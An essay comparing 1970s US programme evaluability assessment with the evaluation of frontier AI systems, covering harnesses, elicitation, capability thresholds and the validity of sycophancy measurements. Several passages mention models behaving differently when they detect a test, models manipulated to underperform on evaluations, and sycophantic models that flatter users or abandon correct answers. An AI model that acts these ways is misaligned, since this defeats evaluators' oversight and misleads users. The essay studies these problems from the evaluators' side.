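# Evaluating frontier AI systems when goals are contested and performance data are limited

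## Four difficulties in evaluating frontier AI systems

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model near the current limit of capability, together with the tools and safeguards it runs with. Evaluating one means measuring how it behaves and estimating how it will behave in other settings, so that people can decide, for example, whether to release it, which safeguards to add, or whether a hospital should buy it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines AI evaluation in much the same way and includes a system's effects on society among the things to measure.

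Programme evaluation is the systematic study of whether a public or social programme works, for whom, and what should change. In the 1970s Joseph Wholey and his colleagues at the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, studied why so many evaluations of US federal programmes had been of little use to the people who paid for them. They found that the parties disagreed about goals, the objectives were unrealistic, data were missing, and managers were unwilling to act on what they learned. People who test frontier AI systems now face all four difficulties, along with some that Wholey did not have to consider.

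### The parts of an AI evaluation

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is a detailed early description of the work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025.

An evaluator starts with a set of tasks, which can be short questions or long jobs with many steps. For computer security, the institute relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the evaluator hides a marker, the flag, in a computer system for the model to find.

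A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot explore a computer. The evaluator therefore runs it inside a harness (UK AISI calls this "scaffolding"), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The harness affects the result because a model with better tools and error handling gets further.

Evaluators next need a scoring rule. Scoring a captured flag or a multiple-choice answer takes no judgement. Open-ended answers are harder to score, so domain experts write a rubric that lists what a full or partly correct answer contains, a second language model grades against the rubric, and the evaluators check its grades against scores from human experts. If a task is too hard for every current model, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close the next model might come, so evaluators give partial credit by breaking the task into milestones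 and counting those completed.

Evaluators also try to draw out the model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. They reword prompts, adjust the settings that control how much its output varies, train the model further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards and improve the harness. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Developing these methods on the same tasks used for scoring makes it look stronger, so evaluators keep the two sets of tasks separate.

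Finally, somebody has to compare the score with something, such as the performance of human experts, novices, or earlier models. For safety questions, the comparison is often with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. UK AISI wanted eventually to tie each threshold to a set of evaluations and define in advance which results would count as above it.

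Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Its 30 per cent score depends on which challenges the evaluators chose, what the harness allowed, whether partial progress earned credit and how many days the evaluators spent on elicitation. Whether that score is alarming depends on the threshold, which depends on an argument about how skill at such challenges could lead to a real attack.

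Automated tests take fewer resources than expert red teaming or uplift studies. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time probing what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without the AI system. UK AISI described a pilot scheme with three tiers. The first tier, automated testing, takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results lead to one to two weeks of testing with more manual work. Large jumps in capability lead to several weeks of full red teaming, sometimes with uplift studies.

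Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent testers test some of them too. Burden and colleagues sort evaluators by purpose: researchers seek scientific understanding, deployers want to know whether a product is fit to sell, and regulators look for guarantees about safety and legal compliance. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they rely on the developer for access. UK AISI's staff considered it essential to have a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests, and to be able to turn off other safeguards. Even so, they judged the science "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

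### Why the federal evaluations disappointed

Federal spending on evaluations of non-defence programmes rose from less than $20 million in the 1969 fiscal year to about $130 million in 1974. Congress and the agencies wanted to know whether the new programmes against poverty, poor schooling and ill health were working. As early as 1971, Howard Freeman admitted in his foreword to Caro's *Readings in Evaluation Research* that the value of research for programme decisions had in some instances been "oversold".

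In *Evaluability Assessment*, Trevisan and Huang (2003) report that study after study then found little effect and gave policymakers and programme staff little they could use, until some people asked whether evaluation was worth the tax money. Evaluators, for their part, complained that programmes had unmeasurable goals or no visible logic connecting the money to the hoped-for result, and that it was sometimes hard even to find the official responsible.

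In 1974 Pamela Horst, Joe Nay, John Scanlon and Wholey published "Program Management and the Federal Evaluator", which proposed asking some questions about a programme before evaluating it. Are the problem, the intervention and the expected outcome defined well enough to measure? Is the chain of assumptions from spending to final impact clear enough to test? Is anyone in charge, and what could that person do in response to the findings? These questions led to evaluability assessment, a short preliminary study of whether an evaluation could give useful answers and what must change first. It is also called exploratory evaluation, the title of Wholey's chapter in the *Handbook of Practical Program Evaluation*.

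In *Evaluability Assessment to Improve Public Health Policies, Programs, and Practices*, Leviton, Khan and colleagues (2010) summarise the problems the Urban Institute group was reacting to. Agencies often judged programmes against unrealistic goals, programme designs lacked logic, and decision makers disagreed about which outcomes mattered and felt little ownership of the findings. Missing data is not on that list, though it was a problem at the time and later guides to evaluability emphasise it.

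### The four difficulties, then and now

Public programmes could often be adopted only because their supporters did not have to agree on goals. Charles Schultze, a former director of the federal Bureau of the Budget, cited the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965. Some supporters saw it as the start of large-scale federal aid to public schools, others wanted to help children in parochial schools, and a third group wanted to reduce poverty. Schultze argued that the bill would have failed if Congress had insisted on agreement about long-run objectives. An evaluator who later asked supporters what the Act was for could therefore get three different but sincere answers.

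In AI, people can use the same term while disagreeing about what an evaluation is for. Burden and colleagues point out that developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to deploy, while organisations considering adopting the system use the same phrase for finding out whether it can automate a particular job. A high score on a demanding chemistry task may please a pharmaceutical company and worry a regulator. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks.

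Unrealistic objectives caused a different problem. Leviton and colleagues observe that many evaluations found no effect because the programme was unfinished or badly flawed, or gave its clients too little to change outcomes. A careful study of such a programme is expensive and mostly confirms what evaluators might have guessed from its budget.

With a frontier AI system, the unrealistic objective tends to be that of the evaluation itself. People want a test to establish the most that a determined, well-resourced person could get a model to do. UK AISI conceded that its methods needed much more work before it could claim to come close to measuring this. Users improve models in unforeseen ways, with new prompts, further training or extra software, so a pre-release result is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. Certifying a system as safe would be an even more demanding objective.

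The third difficulty is missing data. In the 1970s, for example, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration passed federal crime-control money to the states. A House committee reported in 1972 that the agency did not know the purposes of the thousands of state and local projects it was financing, and that neither the agency nor the states had set standards for judging them. BetterEvaluation's *Evaluability assessment* summarises a general distinction that Rick Davies drew in a 2013 working paper for Britain's Department for International Development. Evaluability in principle depends on a programme's theory of how it brings about change, while evaluability in practice depends on whether relevant data exist and whether management systems can supply them.

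Some of the missing data would be dangerous to collect. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people cause mass harm by letting them try, so evaluators use harmless stand-in tasks and must then show that these are good substitutes. Other data would take too many resources to collect. UK AISI reported that its red teamers usually tested each scenario only once, and that uplift studies took too long to cover every domain of concern. A single attempt per scenario can reveal that a failure is possible, but it provides almost no information about how often that failure would occur.

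The last difficulty is that programme managers may not use the evaluation's findings. Wholey's 1979 definition of evaluability assessment, quoted by Trevisan and Huang, includes the question of how far evaluation information "is likely to be used by program management". Harry Havens, who headed programme evaluation at the US General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, argued in a 1981 lecture that an evaluation cut off from the management of the programme generally serves little purpose.

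With frontier AI, the difficulty is that an evaluation can produce a finding without any agreement on what should follow from it. When UK AISI described its early work, it was testing models before release and reporting back to the companies, but it said that evaluators and companies still had to agree on a framework for thresholds and the safeguards required when a model crosses one. Without that framework, a tester can report a worrying result and the developer alone decides what to do about it. Under the EU's AI Act, however, a finding that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" does bring extra legal duties for its developer.

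### Where the comparison with a public programme fails

A general-purpose model has no single agreed aim and is not even confined to one subject, as the 1965 education Act was. The same system may write software, tutor children and answer questions about viruses, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. Evaluators therefore cannot answer the Urban Institute's opening question, whether the problem and the intended outcome are clear enough to measure, for the model as a whole. They can ask it only about one use or one route to harm at a time.

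Evaluations of dangerous capabilities also differ from evaluations of social programmes in what counts as a result. A job-training programme succeeds if its trainees do better on average than similar people without the training. Burden and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as often looking for extreme cases. A single reliable way to get a model to help with an attack matters a good deal, even if the model refuses thousands of other requests, and an average would hide it.

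AI evaluators also have little time. Trevisan and Huang recount an evaluability assessment of the Georgia Research Alliance, a state scheme that funded university research in the hope of creating new industry. Its partnerships took 7 to 15 years to produce significant results, which was inconvenient, but the scheme was still there to study. By contrast, developers replace frontier models within months, and an update or a new tool can change a model even sooner. If evaluators spend half a year negotiating aims with every interested party, few people may still be using the system by the time the test plan is ready. UK AISI saved time by designing its tests, and even drafting its reports, before a model arrived. This preparation can be reused for the next model only if the tests are not tied too closely to the old one.

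A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Programme staff can also change their behaviour for a visiting evaluator, but the evaluator can read old records or talk to former clients. A model has no comparable history of ordinary use before release. Benchmarking, which gives every system the same standard test, assumes that if conditions stay constant, differences in the responses come from the systems themselves. If only one of two models recognises the test, the conditions are no longer effectively the same. UK AISI raised a related worry that somebody might in future manipulate a system to fail particular evaluation tasks, so that its score understated its capabilities.

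Several of these differences stem from the gap between test conditions and real use. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the "evaluation gap": results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. More than 100 experts contributed to their review of the science, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. There is a smaller gap of the same kind between the evaluators' own methods. UK AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because such tests do not mirror real use, and it left open how far a quick test can replace red teaming or an uplift study. The federal evaluators of the 1970s, by contrast, could observe a programme in operation.

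There are five competing views on what an evaluator should do when goals are contested and performance data are limited. Wholey's followers want the parties to agree on aims, and to check that an evaluation could be useful, before any testing begins. Specialists in measurement ask for an explicit definition of a disputed concept before anyone builds a test of it. Others would set stated goals aside and judge a system by its effects in use. A fourth group starts with a decision that a named person has to make and designs the evaluation to inform it. A fifth accepts that the evidence will be incomplete and calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These groups disagree on four questions: whether the parties can settle disputed criteria before results are in, whether thresholds set in advance can be both meaningful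 and achievable, how much limited data can show, and whether evaluation findings change what developers and governments do.

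## Agreeing on aims and checking readiness before testing

Wholey's followers argue that many evaluations are bound to fail before anyone collects data, and that a short preliminary study would have shown this. Their case rests partly on cost. *Maximize Your Evaluation Dollars* (Zedlewski and Murphy, 2006) reports that a rigorous impact evaluation typically cost the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, between $500,000 and $1.5 million. The institute's preliminary studies, called evaluability assessments, took one to five days. If each assessment cost $10,000 in staff time and travel, the assessments would pay for themselves if one in fifty prevented a useless $500,000 evaluation.

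The institute began with common-sense questions about whether a programme was stable, whether its activities could plausibly lead to the intended outcome, whether it had enough participants for firm statistics, and whether an evaluator could separate its effects from everything else going on in the community. A programme that needed 10 to 20 years of follow-up was unsuitable for a two-year evaluation. After staff had read the programmes' files, 20 to 25 per cent of the original candidates typically remained. Nobody evaluated the rejected programmes to see how many would have produced something useful, so the accuracy of the screening is unknown.

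Premature evaluations can also do harm. *Evaluability Assessment: A Tool for Program Development in Corrections*, a monograph by Van Voorhis and Brown for the US National Institute of Corrections, gives the example of prison rehabilitation. In 1974 Robert Martinson concluded that rehabilitation had "no appreciable effect on recidivism", and similar findings followed in education and mental health. But many of the evaluations had measured activities that were not taking place, because the programmes had run into trouble while starting up. Readers concluded that the programmes did not work, when many had not been carried out as planned. The findings helped turn politicians against such programmes, although later reviews of the research were more favourable to rehabilitation.

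An AI evaluator can make the same mistake. If a fault in the test harness stops a model from reaching its tools, the model scores zero, and a careless evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested.

### The six steps

Wholey's 1979 method had eight steps, which he later reduced to six. Hare and Guetterman (2014) list the six in *Evaluability Assessment: Clarifying Organizational Support and Data Availability*, and Leviton and colleagues describe most of the work involved.

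1. **Involve the intended users.** The team finds out who would act on an evaluation and asks for their commitment. This step produces a purpose and a scope.
2. **Clarify the programme's design.** The team reads grant proposals, mission statements and written objectives, and interviews managers, funders, staff and the people the programme serves. It then draws a first logic model, a diagram of how the programme should work.
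3. **Explore the programme's reality.** The team watches the activities and talks to a small sample of staff or clients. It corrects the diagram and writes a critique of the data that the programme collects.
4. **Assess plausibility.** The team judges whether the programme, as it really operates, could achieve its objectives.
5. **Agree on changes.** Managers and the other parties decide what to alter in the programme's design or in the way it runs.
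6. **Agree on the focus and use of any evaluation.** The parties settle the questions, measures and design, and what the users intend to do with the answers.

Lists of the steps vary a little. Leviton and colleagues make comparing possible evaluation designs a separate step, and they draw the process as a loop because a team often has to return to the diagram after seeing the programme at work.

The logic model runs from inputs, such as money and staff, through activities and their direct products to short-term and long-term outcomes. Each link is a testable if-then claim. Leviton and colleagues reproduce a logic model for New York City's day-care rules, which aimed to prevent childhood obesity. In the model, the city changes its health code and trains day-care directors and inspectors. The centres then limit juice to six ounces a day, give children at least an hour of physical activity and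 restrict television. Children drink less juice and move more, and they keep these habits over three to six years. If an evaluation found no change in the children, the evaluator could use the model to check whether the centres had ignored the rules or had followed them without effect.

Testing plausibility means asking whether the outcomes are achievable with the time and resources available. The team considers how managers divide the money among activities, whether staff carry out the activities consistently, and what else is happening around the programme. It relies on earlier research, managers' experience and common sense. Leviton and colleagues call this the core of deciding whether something can be evaluated, since a diagram of the programme is of little use if nobody asks whether the links it shows are believable. The New York rules passed this test because they affected about 300,000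 children and inspectors already visited the centres to enforce them.

Four public-health students assessed an unnamed education programme as a class assignment, and it did not pass the readiness check. The programme taught schoolchildren how their organs work, on the assumption that they would then live healthily. The manager thought of it as health education, the teachers wanted help with the science curriculum, and the funder expected good publicity. The students could not get these three groups to agree on its aims. The students concluded that the exhibits were unlikely to change anyone's way of life but might achieve the other aims, and suggested improvements and some cheap data to collect for each aim.

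The next step depends on the findings. If the logic is plausible and the data exist, the users can commission an evaluation. If the activities are too weak for the objective, managers can strengthen them, revise the objective to one the programme could meet, or stop the programme. Lowering an objective requires more care when it is a safety limit. Van Voorhis and Brown's list of options, which they take from the evaluator M. F. Smith, also includes doing nothing and ignoring the assessment.

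Wholey's later versions set four conditions for going ahead: the parties have agreed on realistic goals, they have defined the information they need, evaluators can obtain the data, and the intended users are willing and able to use the findings. Hare and Guetterman note that Wholey added the data condition only in these later versions. They suspect the early method neglected data because organisations in the 1970s had few information systems to examine.

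### Georgia's research alliance

*Using an evaluability assessment to select methods* (Youtie, Bozeman and Shapira, 1999), which Trevisan and Huang summarise, applies the method to the Georgia Research Alliance, where people disagreed about aims. The alliance linked six research universities. It recruited prominent researchers in fields such as telecommunications and human genetics and gave them extra money, hoping they would work with industry on commercial products. After several years it still had no formal evaluation plan and no wide agreement on objectives.

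The assessment team first reviewed how other states evaluated technology programmes and found 11 methods. It then interviewed leading researchers, university administrators and business executives. The universities saw the alliance as a way to produce more research, while the businesses wanted marketable products. The team also had to allow for a wait of 7 to 15 years for results, indirect links between investment and outcome, and the effect of economic cycles on the outcome.

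The team kept both sides' aims by planning a periodic assessment for the programme's managers and the other interested parties, and a separate comprehensive evaluation for policymakers. The managers would not have to wait 15 years for usable findings, and nobody would have to present an early count of partnerships as proof of economic growth. Trevisan and Huang credit the plan with producing timely and useful findings but report none of them, so the case is better evidence of good planning than of good results.

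AI evaluators could copy the arrangement. A hospital considering a model and a regulator worried about its misuse can use different tests, as long as each knows which test is for whom.

### The record

US agencies took up the method quickly and then mostly dropped it. Leviton and colleagues count more than 50 evaluability assessments in the late 1970s and the 1980s, 33 of them between 1980 and 1985. They report only eight for 1986 to 2000. Wholey had promoted the method from a senior post in the federal health department, and its use fell sharply after he left government. Managers presumably did not find the assessments indispensable, or they would have kept paying for them. Interest revived after a 1993 law required federal agencies to measure their performance, and by 2010 Leviton and her co-authors had conducted more than 100.

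Few of the early assessments led to a full evaluation, which counts against a method designed to prepare for one. Its defenders can reply that some programmes didn't deserve an evaluation, and that an honest conversation about a programme's flaws may give managers what they need. Leviton and colleagues partly accept this, but warn that managers sometimes treat a favourable assessment as evidence of success, when it can show only that a programme might work.

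The evidence is stronger that assessments find real obstacles. In 2000 the British consultancy ITAD examined 28 human rights and governance projects that Sweden's aid agency had funded in four countries. BetterEvaluation reports that the consultants scored each project on 19 criteria. Missing data was the most common problem, followed by design faults such as unclear purposes and the difficulty of attributing effects to the project. The consultants could still recommend evaluation methods that might work. BetterEvaluation also advises against an assessment when the planned evaluation is cheap or the project is obviously impossible to evaluate, since the assessment would then save little.

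It is largely unknown whether evaluability assessments improve later evaluations. Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter (2020), in *Evaluability perspectives*, note that the field has no empirically validated way of conducting them and little systematic evidence that they are effective. The argument that they produce savings therefore depends mostly on reasoning about costs and on practitioners' experience.

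Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter also asked what evaluators mean when they call a programme evaluable. They analysed responses from 86 evaluators in the United States, 26 in the United Kingdom, 79 in Brazil and 38 in South Africa. Each evaluator did a Q-sort, placing 19 statements in five categories from "not at all important" to "essential" so that researchers could look for shared patterns. The statements covered such things as a clear theory of change, accessible data and the authority of the people involved.

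The statistical analysis identified four views. Evaluators in all four countries held a "theory-driven" view, which prioritises explaining how a programme should work and checking that staff deliver it as planned. A "utilisation-focused" view, found in every country except the United Kingdom, prioritises the openness, authority and agreement of the interested parties. Some British evaluators combined these two views. Some Brazilian evaluators held an "implementation-focused" view, which requires little more than a delivery plan, accessible data and enough money to measure whether the programme followed the plan.

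The researchers describe 62 per cent of the participants as having fragmented views. Nobody should apply that percentage to evaluators in general, because the Q-sort method identifies patterns of opinion without estimating how common they are, and the participants were not a random sample. The finding still matters for anyone hoping to use the method on AI. Two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same test, one accepting it because its logic is clear and the other rejecting it because the people who would have to act on it do not agree. Before starting, a team would need to say which conditions it considers essential.

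### An illustration: has AI doubled the pace of AI development?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For one of them, the test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company's published account of the model's tests, Anthropic concluded that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". The following application of Wholey's six steps illustrates what an assessor might do with that test.

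**Users.** The assessor would start with the people at Anthropic who decide on safeguards under the policy. The company's researchers and engineers would also have to take part, since the evidence is about their work, and so would an outside reviewer. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had already reviewed the case on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It is sensible to ask such a reviewer beforehand what evidence it would accept.

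**Design.** The logic model for this threshold might be that Claude writes code and runs experiments, so researchers finish more projects, better models arrive sooner, and the company has less time to update its safeguards. The parties have to agree on what each term in the test covers. "AI-attributable" should exclude any increase that would have come from hiring more people or buying more computer chips. Suppose the pace doubles, but extra staff and chips alone would have raised it by 25 per cent. If the effects multiply, AI accounts for a factor of 2 ÷ 1.25, or 1.6, and the company is still below the threshold.

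The baseline matters just as much. Suppose AI makes each year's pace 1.5 times the previous year's. The pace never doubles from one year to the next, but after two years it is more than double the starting year's (2.25 times). The parties also need to say how many months count as "sustained".

Next, the assessor would look at the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. On CORE-Bench, models went from about 20 per cent to near the maximum score in fifteen months, but the benchmark tests only one skill, reproducing published research.

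Anthropic has several internal measures of how much Claude contributes to its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits. The Decoder reports that code output per engineer rose eightfold, but that the real gain in productivity is unclear. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate was 26 per cent in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an assessor would want people to check a sample of them.

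The company had also surveyed its staff, but METR concluded that the survey results cited in the February report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and had found in its own earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

**Plausibility.** All these measures belong to the early part of the logic model, and the threshold is about the later part. The size of the gap depends on a rule from computing called Amdahl's law, which Anthropic itself invokes: speeding up one part of a process leaves the slower parts to limit the whole. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

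1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes 40 per cent of model development time, and the eightfold rise in output means that coding is eight times faster, the whole process runs about 1.5 times faster. Its speed would double only if coding had taken about 57 per cent of the time. Human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, so it is reasonable to assume that other work stays slow, though AI could speed up review as well. The calculation doesn't include the share of code that Claude writes. Engineers could hand over nearly all their coding and still save little time if they then spent the day checking it.

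An assessor would probably advise Anthropic to measure the pace of research more directly before relying on the test. The company could record how long comparable research projects take from proposal to result, and how much staff and computing power they use. It could also randomly assign some tasks to be done with less AI help, although managers might refuse to slow down valuable work for a measurement.

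METR also thought that Anthropic's argument in the February report missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it does not assess Opus 5. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model is not close to substituting for its research staff and does not cross the acceleration threshold.

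Finally, the users would write down what they will do if the answer is yes, no or unclear. If it is yes, they should apply the stronger safeguards that the policy requires at the threshold. They need a separate rule for an unclear answer, because the figures above could easily leave the question unresolved. They also need a date for asking the question again, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 about two months after Opus 5.

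On the measures described here, the test is not yet ready to support strong conclusions. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 is wrong. The arithmetic shows how the company could see very large increases in code and still be some way from a doubling.

### When the parties will not agree

Critics can object that the method depends on an agreement nobody will reach. Leviton and colleagues concede that disagreements rooted in self-interest or ideology may never be resolved, and say that a programme may not be ready for evaluation while its parties remain divided. If AI evaluators followed that advice strictly, anyone who didn't want an evaluation could prevent it by continuing to disagree, and the developer could keep selling the model in the meantime.

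Agreement might also come too easily, because the developer owns the records, employs the people who understand them and knows which measures will look good. Smith recommended a working group mainly of staff who run the programme, which for an AI company would mean its own employees. Van Voorhis and Brown had reservations about such a group even for prisons, partly because many programmes could not spare the staff. People who might suffer from a model's misuse are unlikely to take part. Leviton and colleagues describe concept mapping, in which a broad range of participants propose and rate what an evaluation should examine, but it takes three rounds and participants can find it burdensome.

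An evaluability assessment can be useful without consensus, which is a fair answer to the first objection. The students recorded three aims and suggested data for each, and the team in Georgia made plans that allowed for the difference. An AI evaluator could likewise write down the competing criteria, test against each and report the results separately. Setting a deadline of days or weeks would help, with temporary safeguards in force until the parties finish.

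The second has only a partial answer. Leviton and colleagues value the written record that an assessment leaves, because it makes it harder for people to claim after a disappointing result that the evaluator misunderstood the programme or measured the wrong outcomes. A developer that has put its baseline in writing can't quietly switch to a more convenient one later. But the record binds the developer only to what it agreed, which may have been a weak test from the start. An outside assessor with access to the internal data should therefore lead the work and publish the objections of anyone who refused to sign.

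## Defining a disputed concept before measuring it

Recording each party's aims separately does not help much if the parties use the same word for different things. A developer, a regulator and a parent may all want a chatbot to be less "sycophantic" and learn only after seeing the scores that one of them meant flattery and another meant factual errors.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI poses the same problem as measuring democracy or ideology, which social scientists have been doing for over fifty years. Political scientists can't measure a country's level of democracy directly, so they have to decide which observable features count, such as competitive elections or a free press. Those who choose different features may rank the same countries differently. Wallach and colleagues think that mathematical reasoning and stereotyping are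 concepts of this kind, and they want evaluators to write down what such a term means before building a test of it. Wholey's followers would first try to get the parties to agree, whereas this approach lets them keep disagreeing as long as they can all read the evaluator's definition.

### Four levels and four processes

The framework is a variant of one that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

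- the background concept, which is everything that people associate with a term
- the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things an evaluator can observe
- the measurement instrument, which is the set of procedures and materials that produce the numbers, such as instructions for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule
- the measurements themselves.

Four processes link the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, and application uses the instrument on data. Interrogation checks whether the instrument and its measurements are valid, and it can lead the evaluator to rewrite the definition.

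Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups. An evaluator starts from the general idea and chooses some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then uses research in linguistics and social psychology to identify possible patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. For each pattern, the evaluator defines an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in a model's output, and adds the counts together. Instructions for annotators are written only after these steps.

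Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets different people judge each one. A disabled user can say whether the list of patterns leaves out something important, but checking whether the annotators applied the list correctly is a more technical task.

Many designers of AI tests seem to build the test without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, define it only broadly, so the crowdworkers they relied on had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop version of the argument, gives two definitions of hate speech, one covering speech that promotes violence and the other covering speech that denies the basic standing of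 vulnerable groups. A calmly worded essay arguing that a minority should lose the vote would be hate speech under the second definition but probably not under the first.

### Sycophancy at each level

Sycophancy is a good test of the method because researchers have measured it in many ways. In AI research the word loosely means that a model adapts its answers to please the user, even when the answers are wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five approaches to measuring it. Some researchers tell the model who the user is and see whether its answers shift to suit that person. Others ask "Are you sure?" and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The other three approaches are inserting misleading terms into a question, pairing an image with a false description, and asking a second language model to label the replies.

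These approaches don't measure the same thing. When a test tells the model about the user, sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from personalisation, which many users want. None of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes two further variants. SYCON Bench records how quickly and how often a model changes its position under sustained pressure, while ELEPHANT measures excessive validation of users' desired self-image.

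An evaluator who wants a systematized concept has to choose among these meanings. Here are two possible definitions.

- *Giving way*: the model drops an answer after the user objects without offering a reason.
- *Endorsing an error*: the model ends up agreeing with a claim by the user that needed correcting.

Both definitions are defensible. A model that yields to bare insistence is not weighing evidence, even if the user is right. But a user who was right loses nothing when the model concedes, so an evaluator worried about false beliefs would count only errors. SycoDrift, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* also describes, accounts for the second concern by labeling each user claim for validity, stakes and openness, so that a grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

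The instrument for either definition could be a set of annotator instructions, with examples and counterexamples, and a rule for settling disagreements between annotators. The evaluator also has to say which conversations the result covers, because the rate in ordinary use may differ from the rate under deliberate attempts to pressure the model. An unreleased model has no ordinary users yet, and Wallach and colleagues warn against simply replaying messages that people sent to an older system, because what a user writes depends on the previous reply. Simulated users are an alternative, but they need careful checking.

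Suppose that annotators read 100 conversations with each of two models. The figures in this table are invented.

| What happened | Model X | Model Y | Giving way? | Endorsing an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right, then gave way to a mistaken user | 12 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Model was wrong, then gave way to a user who was right but gave no reason | 18 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Model agreed with a mistaken user from the start | 6 | 20 | No | Yes |
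| None of these | 64 | 70 | No | No |

If sycophancy means giving way, the rate is 30 per cent for model X and 10 per cent for model Y. If it means endorsing an error, the rate is 18 per cent for X and 25 per cent for Y. The ranking reverses even though the transcripts are the same and the annotators made no mistakes. Reading another thousand conversations would not settle which model is more sycophantic, because the disagreement is about which responses to count.

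The rate also depends on the choice of denominator. If the user was mistaken in 45 of the conversations with X, the model had only 45 opportunities to endorse an error, and the 18 cases give a rate of 40 per cent. That rate is as defensible as 18 per cent but sounds much worse.

### Kinds of validity

Nobody knows each model's true level of sycophancy, so a measurement of it can't be checked directly. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend collecting seven kinds of indirect evidence about whether an instrument is valid.

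Face validity is whether the definition, the instrument and the results look reasonable. For example, a colleague might object that the definition of *giving way* penalises a model for accepting a valid correction. Anyone can make this check, but it is subjective and should be used alongside other evidence.

A measure has content validity if its definition reflects the most important aspects of the background concept and its instrument matches that definition. To assess this, the evaluator considers whether people dispute the concept (contestedness), whether the definition includes all the relevant phenomena and only those (substantive validity), and whether the rule for combining the indicators makes sense (structural validity). Both definitions of sycophancy above fall short on substantive validity because they miss a model that calls every user's poem a masterpiece but doesn't give way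 or endorse any claim. A bug that left one indicator out of the total would be a structural fault.

An instrument has convergent validity if its scores resemble those from a validated instrument for the same or a similar concept. An evaluator could compare the annotators' labels with those of a classifier trained on the same definition. If the labels differ, at least one of the instruments is probably faulty. The difference is harder to interpret if the classifier was trained on another definition.

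A measure has discriminant validity if its scores differ from measurements of things that ought to be different. A sycophancy score that rises and falls with politeness may only be measuring politeness. Sycophancy can be hard to separate from other traits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a link between sycophancy and empathy, and also reports that people viewed one facet of sycophancy, excitement, positively.

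Hypothesis validity is whether the scores confirm something already known about the concept. In one such check of the sycophancy scale, models prompted to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three facets, as expected. Predictive validity is whether the scores predict something that is known to be related to the concept but isn't part of its definition. An evaluator could test whether models with high sycophancy scores before release later draw more complaints from users who relied on bad advice.

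Consequential validity concerns the effects of defining and measuring the concept. If the developer of X trained the model to give way less often, the model might also stop conceding to the 18 users who were right. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a developer who uses measurements of demeaning text to suppress it. The developer might also block advice to members of the affected groups who want to write about their own lives.

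There is no agreed point at which an instrument becomes valid enough. Wallach and colleagues call this one of the trickiest parts of the process. They say only that the standard should be higher when more depends on the result, and that evaluators must repeat the validity checks when they use an instrument in a new context.

### What existing benchmarks measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmark designers define a concept before measuring it. They selected 445 papers from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, up to 2024. Each paper introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and 29 experts coded the papers.

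Benchmark designers defined the concept they were measuring in 78.2 per cent of cases. Reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Of the papers, 53.4 per cent gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

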